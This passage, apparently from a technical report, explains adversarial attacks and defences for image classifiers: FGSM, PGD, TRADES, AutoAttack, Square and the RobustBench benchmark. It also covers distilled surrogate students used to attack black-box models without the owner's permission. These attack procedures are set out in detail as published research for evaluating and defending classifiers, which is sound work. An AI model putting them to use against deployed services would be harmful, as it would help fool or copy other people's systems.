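# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers trained with self-training and distillation

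## What do adversarial robustness, self-training and distillation mean?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. Self-training and distillation both train a classifier on another model's outputs, instead of or alongside human labels. Self-training was originally used to learn from unlabelled images, and distillation to compress a large model into a small one. Researchers have since tried both as defences against deliberately altered images, with results ranging from solid gains to no improvement.

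In this report, an image classifier is a neural network that takes an array of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would alter its answer. For every network and image they tested, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, they added so much noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large (a standard deviation of 0.06 against 1, on pixel values between 0 and 1) reduced accuracy to 0%.

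To say how small a change must be, researchers fix a norm and a budget $\epsilon$. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the list of amounts added to each pixel value. The two usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets an attacker change every value by up to eight levels at once. An $\ell_2$ budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone.

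Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, SVHN or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32×32 pixels, in ten classes of common objects. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits from photographs of house numbers. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports 73,000 SVHN training images and an extra set of 531,000. The commonly used 2012 version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still uses both.

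A value of $\epsilon$ means little without its norm and scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a perturbation that moves each of them by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, which is about 55 times its $\ell_\infty$ length. Many networks also rescale their inputs before the first layer, so the same $\epsilon$ would allow a different perturbation if it were applied to the rescaled values. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) avoids this by putting the rescaling inside the classifier and measuring every budget on raw pixel values between 0 and 1.

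### Robust error, and what an attack can prove

The ordinary error of a classifier $f$ is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn image wrong. Its robust error, in the form that Carmon and colleagues use, is

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{robust}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big(\exists\, x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\big),$$

the probability that at least one point in the ball around the image gets a wrong label. A single bad point is enough, however well the classifier does on the rest of the ball. Robust accuracy is one minus this number.

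*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and boundary error, which is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. In the paper's toy example, points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no ordinary error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50%, so it is more robust despite being less accurate. The example shows that high accuracy does not in general imply robustness, but it proves nothing about photographs, because real classes do not alternate at invisible distances.

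One misclassified point $x'$ inside the ball is enough to show that the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm it by running the classifier once on $x'$. An attack that finds no such point doesn't show that the classifier is robust, because the rest of the ball remains unsearched. For CIFAR-10, the ball has $2^{3072}$ corners alone. Checking every point is generally computationally intractable, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out, so experimenters run an attack and report an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, if a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right and an attack breaks 4,000 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 50%, because a different attack might break some of the remaining 5,000.

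When an attack fails to find adversarial examples, the strength of that evidence for robustness depends on both the attack and the defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) suggests running the same attack on a version of the defence altered so that it certainly has adversarial examples. If the attack misses them, its failure on the original defence is little evidence of robustness. Even respected attacks can be far off. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports an MNIST network on which two attacks gave upper bounds more than 22% apart.

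A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists in the ball. Certified accuracy is the share of images with such a proof. Randomized smoothing, one way to obtain it, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. Most figures in this literature are upper bounds because they come from attacks.

### FGSM and PGD on two pixels

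Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on an image $x$ with label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right class. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

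The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For each pixel the gradient's sign tells whether a brighter or a darker value raises the loss, and the pixel moves the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many steps of a smaller size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient each time:

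$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

Suppose a classifier scores a two-pixel image as $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 0.1$, where a positive score means class A and a negative one means class B. The image $x = (0.6,\ 0.4)$ belongs to class A and scores 0.3, so the classifier is right. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon = 0.05$, an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.05. Lowering the score raises the loss, so the signs of the loss gradient are $(-1, +1)$. FGSM therefore darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by 0.05 each, which gives $(0.55,\ 0.45)$. The new score is $1.65 - 1.80 + 0.1 = -0.05$, so the classifier now predicts B.

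PGD with $\alpha = 0.02$ first moves to $(0.58,\ 0.42)$, where the score is 0.16 and the answer is still A. The second step reaches $(0.56,\ 0.44)$, where the score is 0.02. The third would land on $(0.54,\ 0.46)$, outside the budget, so the projection pulls it back to $(0.55,\ 0.45)$, the point FGSM reached in one step. The two methods must agree for a linear classifier because the gradient points the same way everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues show that FGSM is then exactly the worst-case attack. It lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here $0.05 \times 7 = 0.35$, and no other change within the budget lowers it more.

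Robustness also depends on the norm. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05, the score can fall by at most $0.05 \times \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 0.25$, which leaves it at 0.05 and the answer correct. The classifier is therefore robust on this image to an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05, but not to an $\ell_\infty$ budget of the same size.

Random noise is less effective than either attack. In the example, if each pixel moves up or down by 0.05 at random, only one of the four combinations flips the answer. With more pixels, a flip becomes much less likely. When all $n$ weights are of similar size, the changes in an adversarial perturbation add up and shift the score in proportion to $n$, whereas random changes mostly cancel and shift it in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the adversarial shift is about 55 times larger.

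In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes as the image changes, so one long step can overshoot or go the wrong way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast rather than optimal. PGD is slower and usually stronger. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better.

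### Adversarial training and TRADES

If an attack is a search for the perturbation with the highest loss, the natural defence is to train on whatever the search finds. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Each training step runs PGD against the current weights for a batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. The attack has to run again at every step because the old perturbations stop working as the network changes. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as normal training.

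In an early experiment, adversarial training reduced errors far more than training on random noise did. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Training partly on fresh FGSM examples cut that to 17.9%, while training with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. FGSM is a weak attack, so the 17.9% understates how vulnerable the network remained, but the noise-trained networks faced the same attack and improved little or not at all. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD instead of FGSM and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) still call adversarial training the most effective empirical defence.

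Zhang and colleagues proposed the variant that much later work builds on. Their method, TRADES, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty when the prediction changes nearby:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$ is zero when two probability vectors are equal and grows as they differ more. The TRADES paper puts the two vectors in the other order, but its code, according to Carmon and colleagues, uses the order above. On the two-pixel classifier, with a logistic function turning scores into probabilities, class A has probability 0.574 at the clean image and 0.488 at the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.554 and the divergence is 0.015. With $\beta = 6$, the usual setting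 for CIFAR-10, the TRADES loss is 0.645. Plain adversarial training would use only the loss on the attacked image, which is 0.718.

The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Later methods have reduced this drop in clean accuracy, but *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, still finds a substantial gap, especially on harder datasets.

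The robustness of TRADES comes from the maximum inside its penalty. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that compares predictions on the clean image and on a copy with random Gaussian noise. It kept 94.6% clean accuracy but had 0.15% robust accuracy under PGD, against 56.6% for TRADES. The 56.6% is an upper bound, because a stronger attack can lower it. The same network had 81.6% accuracy under L-BFGS, an older attack, 56.4% under PGD with 1,000 steps instead of 20, and 55.4% when Carmon and colleagues tuned PGD themselves at nearly the same budget.

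The label $y$ appears only in the first term of the TRADES loss. The second term penalises changes in the model's prediction when the image is perturbed, whatever that prediction is, so it can be computed on the unlabelled images used in self-training.

### Self-training

Self-training is one of the oldest ways of using unlabelled data. In the version of Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, it goes as follows:

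1. Train a teacher on the labelled images $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled images $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_m$ and record its outputs $\tilde{y}_j$ as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a student on both sets together, minimising $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j L(\theta, \tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$.

The student can then serve as the next teacher, and the cycle can repeat. A pseudo-label is "hard" if it is a single class and "soft" if it is the teacher's whole probability vector.

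Pseudo-labels add no information beyond what is already in the teacher, and they reproduce its mistakes. With soft labels, a student that matched the teacher's outputs perfectly could not reduce its training loss any further. Any improvement over the teacher must therefore come from the larger range of images or from making the student's task harder than the teacher's, as Noisy Student does with random noise.

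Wrong pseudo-labels are a fairly small concern for robustness. Carmon and colleagues observe that the labelled images in a dataset like CIFAR-10 are enough to train an accurate classifier, but not a robust one. The pseudo-labels are therefore mostly right, and the student mainly needs training on many different images to make its predictions stable. Their robust self-training keeps the first two steps of self-training and uses a robust loss such as TRADES in the third.

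### Distillation

Distillation also trains a student on a teacher's outputs, but it relies on the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. In an example from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a good classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A plain "BMW" label doesn't contain this information.

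The trouble is that a well-trained network puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the rest is too small to influence the student. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide by a temperature $T$ in the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw class scores (logits) $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat gives logits of 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for lorry.

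| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 40.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% |

Changing the temperature $T$ does not change the order of the class probabilities, so the predicted class stays the same. At $T = 4$, the probabilities used to train the student indicate that the image is more like a dog than a lorry. At $T = 20$, all three probabilities are closer to one third.

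The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher and goes back to $T = 1$ for use. Where true labels exist, the loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

$$(1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\ q^{(1)}\big) + a\,T^2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p^{(T)},\ q^{(T)}\big),$$

with $p^{(T)}$ for the teacher's softened output and $q^{(T)}$ for the student's. The factor $T^2$ is there because gradients from the soft targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, and without it a change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels.

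In their first test, on MNIST, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large one's outputs at $T = 20$ reduced its errors to 74. In a variant, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After a correction to one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had learned what a 3 looks like only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on other digits. Both results are for ordinary test images, with no attacker. High-temperature distillation between networks of the same architecture was proposed as a defence later in 2015.

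### How the two differ, and what neither contains

Self-training needs new unlabelled images and can use hard pseudo-labels, whereas distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, can reuse the original training images, and usually trains a student smaller than the teacher. Xie and colleagues distinguish the two in a similar way and add that their own student is at least as large as its teacher. Distillation can also use unlabelled images. Hinton and colleagues expressly allow a transfer set made up entirely of them, so Xie and colleagues go too far in saying that distillation does not consider unlabelled data. Self-training with soft pseudo-labels on new images is nearly the same procedure as distillation on an unlabelled transfer set, and researchers tend to choose the name according to their purpose.

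Neither the self-training loss nor the distillation loss contains a maximum over perturbations, which matters for robustness. Both measure the student's error on the images it is shown, perhaps with random changes, and never on the worst nearby image. Carmon and colleagues trained a student with an ordinary loss on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 pseudo-labelled images. It reached 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. A student trained on the same images with a robust loss reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy.

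Few experiments cleanly separate the effects of these techniques. Noisy Student combines a teacher's labels with extra images and random noise, while adversarial distillation uses a robust teacher's soft labels in the min-max problem of adversarial training. Even when a method of this kind achieves higher robust accuracy under a strong attack, it is unclear whether the gain comes from the teacher's labels, the added noise, the extra images or the adversarial training.

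## How is robustness tested with and without access to the model?

A measured robust accuracy is only as good as the attack behind it, and the available attacks depend on what the attacker can see.

| What the attacker has | Attacks that fit |
|---|---|
| The network's weights, and so its gradients | White-box attacks such as FGSM and PGD |
| The probability of every class, for any image sent to the network | Score-based query attacks |
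| Only the predicted class | Decision-based attacks |
| A different model for the same task | Transfer attacks |

Someone attacking a commercial image service usually faces one of the last three settings, all of which are black-box. Researchers still rely mainly on white-box tests because they want the lowest upper bound on robust accuracy they can get.

### What changes the result of a white-box attack

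PGD requires choosing the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts from new random points, and the loss to maximize. A poor choice for any of these makes the network look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from twice the budget $\epsilon$ to a hundredth of it. The loss levelled off after a few steps, at a value that depended on the step size. It kept rising for longer only with extremely small steps, which gave no better results. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. The TRADES network described earlier still had 56.4% accuracy after 1,000 steps of PGD, but Croce and Hein's set of attacks lowered it to 53.1%.

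Restarts can matter much more. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) used an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5 to attack an MNIST network trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. PGD left 69.2% accuracy with one start, 51.3% with ten and 36.0% with a hundred. A single run of their black-box attack left 2.4%, so even PGD with a hundred starts greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

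The choice of loss matters because the usual one, cross-entropy, can lose its gradient. With logits $z_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

Every coefficient here shrinks as the network becomes more confident. The cat photograph from the last section has logits of 8, 4 and 0. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 leaves its decision on every image unchanged, but lowers the probability of "dog" for this photograph to about $e^{-400}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. All the coefficients then become zero, so PGD has no direction to move in, even though the same adversarial examples still exist.

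Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again. They proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

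where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph it equals $-4/8 = -0.5$, and it is still $-0.5$ after the multiplication by 100. The loss of the Carlini–Wagner attack uses the bare difference of logits, so it avoids the vanishing probabilities but still changes with scale.

Across 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, the best fixed setting of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.5% with the DLR loss. A version that adjusts its step size automatically reduced it to 54.0% and 48.5%, respectively. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR therefore lowered average accuracy by 4.3 to 5.5 points, while automating the step size lowered it by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

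### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that experimenters would not have to tune an attack for each new defence. Its main component is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, long enough to cross the whole ball. In a run of 100 steps, it has checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same. After halving the step size, it continues from the best point found so far. This schedule lets APGD explore the ball early in the run and refine the best point later.

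AutoAttack consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps without restarts.
2. APGD on a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. It takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, with the same nine targets and 100 steps for each.
4. Square, a black-box attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

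An image counts as robust only if it survives all four, which takes 1,900 white-box steps and 5,000 queries.

PGD searches for the highest loss inside a fixed ball, while FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The experimenter then checks whether that perturbation fits the budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards it. The two-pixel classifier in the last section has a flat boundary, so FAB's result is exact. Dividing the score of 0.3 by the sum of the absolute weights, 7, gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.043, which is inside the budget of 0.05. The $\ell_2$ distance is $0.3/5 = 0.06$, which is outside it.

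The four attacks fail on different networks. The table shows the accuracy of five networks from Croce and Hein's test under each attack. Chan and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both published their networks as defences in 2020.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
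| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

Targeted DLR was the most effective attack overall on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any network, whereas cross-entropy APGD was once 89 points behind. FAB gave the lowest robust accuracy of any single attack on the network with vanishing gradients, but it found no adversarial examples on the network by Xiao and colleagues, where Square was the most effective. Square was also the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks.

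Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. For the other network, the original paper's figure was 0.03 points lower, from a PGD attack with 180 restarts. These results are good evidence that researchers had been under-testing their defences. They don't show that AutoAttack finds every adversarial example, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test.

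### Attacks without gradients

A transfer attack can work without any output from the target. The attacker computes adversarial examples on another model, called a surrogate, and submits them to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. The attack doesn't use the target's gradients, so masking them gives no protection. How well it works depends on the pair of models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, found that adversarial examples transferred strongly between ordinary networks, between robust networks, and from ordinary to robust ones, but poorly from robust networks to ordinary ones. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness because a different surrogate might have succeeded.

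Score-based attacks query the target model directly and read its class probabilities. The obvious approach is to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the probabilities change. On a CIFAR-10 image, increasing and decreasing each value takes 6,144 queries per gradient estimate. If the network masks its gradient, the estimate is no more useful to the attacker than the true gradient.

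Square does without gradients altogether. Its $\ell_\infty$ version is a random search:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, with a side length set by a fixed schedule.
3. For each colour channel, pick a random sign and move every pixel in the square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from its original value, clipping any value that leaves the valid range.
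4. Send the new image to the network and compute the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class.
5. Keep the change if the margin has shrunk, and undo it otherwise.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the network gives a wrong answer or the queries run out.

On a 224-pixel-wide ImageNet photograph, the square starts about 50 pixels across and shrinks to 3 over 10,000 queries. Each new pattern is random noise, which rarely fools a network by itself, but the search keeps only the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake, and their effects accumulate.

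Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design on an ordinary ImageNet network (ResNet-50) with $\epsilon = 0.05$. Square fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly, after 73 queries on average. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square took 339 queries. They attribute the difference to the filters in convolutional networks, which process small square patches. A square change covers more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. Robust networks are much harder to fool. On the network by Carmon and colleagues, Square alone overestimates robust accuracy by seven percentage points compared with the full AutoAttack.

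Decision-based attacks get even less information, because the network returns only a label. Every image with the right label looks equally good to the attacker, so Square's rule for keeping a change no longer applies. Many of these attacks therefore start from an image that the network already gets wrong and move it towards the original while the label stays wrong. Croce and colleagues note that RayS, one of the strongest attacks of this kind at the time, still tended to overestimate robust accuracy, even compared with the figures in the defences' own papers. High robust accuracy under a label-only attack may therefore reflect the attacker's lack of information more than the network's robustness.

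### What it means when a black-box attack does better

An attacker who has the model's weights can also run any black-box attack, so the true robust accuracy can't be higher against this attacker than against one without the weights. If a black-box attack finds adversarial examples that PGD, a white-box attack, missed, then PGD either had poor settings or followed gradients that didn't lead to those examples.

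The network by Xiao and colleagues is the clearest case. Their paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks lowered this figure, and Square then lowered it by more than ten further points, to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues took this drop as a sign that even 18.5% was too high. They reran Square with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient-based attacks.

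A defence may still be robust when a black-box attack beats gradient-based ones. On the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, Square beat all three of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. With 50 restarts, it reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%, which came after years of attempts with no limit on computation. The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack had needed more effort, but the network was about as robust as researchers had thought.

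### RobustBench

A network's accuracy on the same images depends on the attack used. The RobustBench user guide, which appears on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, gives an example using the network by Carmon and colleagues and 50 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy is 58% under a standard PGD attack, 54% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 52% once APGD with DLR is added. If two papers used different attacks from this list, a six-point gap between their defences could come from the attacks alone.

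RobustBench gives every network the same test. It uses the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets, including 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for both datasets. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves and ask for a public paper and the network's weights. They also mark networks trained with extra data, which matters for comparing self-training methods with others.

To enter, a classifier must meet three conditions, each of which keeps out a kind of defence that AutoAttack can't test reliably:

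- Its gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general. Defences that round pixel values to a few levels fail this condition, because gradient-based attacks get no direction from them.
- It must give the same output every time it sees the same image. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and robust accuracy itself becomes ambiguous if the answer changes from run to run. A student trained with dropout can still enter, as long as dropout is off when it classifies.
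- It must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They admit that the limits may bias the leaderboard and say they would lift them if a reliable standard test appeared. For now, if a randomised defence is missing from the leaderboard, that is not evidence against it.

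The conditions don't catch everything, so the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy found by any attack, which can change the ranking. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the MeanSparse network has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 44.78%, but ranks second because a modified APGD lowered its accuracy to 42.25%. The top-ranked network has 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% under the best known attack.

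RobustBench is still the usual test, but its rankings are out of date. In April 2026, the newest entries on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard were from 2024. In May 2026, its package page still listed the same entry conditions and invited attacks designed for particular defences. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* called RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind but criticised its lack of ordinary networks for comparison. For defences from 2025 and 2026, readers often have only the AutoAttack figure from the defence's own paper.

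### Distilled students as surrogates

A black-box attacker can use distillation to make a surrogate. As in ordinary distillation, the attacker sends images to the target, records its probabilities and trains a student on them, but does so without the owner's permission. Because the attacker has the student's weights, they can run PGD on it to find adversarial examples, some of which may also fool the target.

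*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) repeats this in a loop. They train a student on the teacher's probabilities for a few images, including the one they want to attack. They then run PGD on the student and send the resulting images to the teacher. If the teacher isn't fooled, they add those images and the teacher's outputs to the training set, retrain the student and try again. Each failed attempt adds training data close to the target image, where the student and teacher disagree.

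Lukyanov and colleagues used ordinary ResNet-50 networks as teachers, with 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100, and set the $\ell_\infty$ budget to 0.05, or about 13/255. With a very small convolutional student and only ten starting images, the attack needed an average of 33 queries on CIFAR-10 to find its first adversarial example, against 368 for Square. About two thirds of the student's adversarial examples fooled the CIFAR-10 teacher. With a larger student, a ResNet-18, the attack needed 530 queries, more than Square, because it had to start with 600 images. The comparison with other attacks is loose, since the budgets differ, some of the figures come from other papers and the averages leave out failed attacks. They also tested no robust teacher, so the small query counts apply only to undefended networks.

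They also prove that the loop eventually succeeds, under four assumptions:

- On every image sent so far, each student predicts the teacher's class and matches each of its probabilities to within $\gamma/4$, for some small $\gamma$.
- The difference between student and teacher changes at a limited rate inside the ball, with the same limit $\beta$ for every student.
- PGD finds an adversarial example for every student.
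- The teacher returns its full probabilities. The proof does not cover a teacher that returns only a label.

The proof relies on the ball having finite size, which means that an endless series of failed examples must eventually include one within $\gamma/(4\beta)$ of an earlier one. The current student has trained on that earlier example and nearly matches the teacher there. The gap between student and teacher can grow by at most $\gamma/4$ over that distance, so they nearly agree on the new example too. If the student is confident enough in its wrong answer, the teacher must give the same wrong answer.

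This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The theorem puts no limit on the number of rounds, and therefore none on queries. The proof also sets $\gamma$ according to the last student's confidence, although $\gamma$ already determines how closely that student had to match the teacher. In effect, it assumes that the students stay confident in their wrong answers however small $\gamma$ is. If the teacher is robust on an image, no adversarial example exists, so at least one of the assumptions must fail. The theorem therefore only describes how to find a weakness that the teacher already has.

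Adversarial examples computed on a student can also fool networks that had no part in its training. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with two teachers, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, and attacked a third network, GoogLeNet. PGD examples from a student whose teachers alternated every four epochs fooled GoogLeNet 95% of the time, and those from a student that learned from both at once fooled it 93% of the time. Examples computed on the two teachers together succeeded 96% of the time, but generating 10,000 of them took 201 seconds, compared with 33 for the student with alternating teachers. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 5 cut that student's success rate from 95% to 85%. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that very soft targets blur the decision boundaries on which the attack depends.

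The perturbations in this study were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 25 on the 0–255 scale, while the usual 8/255 budget limits it to at most 8. The study also did not include a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary labels alone, so the high success rate could come from the student's architecture and the large perturbations, and distillation may have added little.

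## Does self-training with random noise make a classifier robust?

Self-training with random noise makes a classifier much better at recognising blurred, foggy and unusual photographs, but it gives little protection against an attacker. The main evidence for both findings comes from Noisy Student, a self-training method that Xie and colleagues designed to raise accuracy on ImageNet. Random noise can help prove that a classifier is robust, but only if the noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against and the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image.

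### How Noisy Student works

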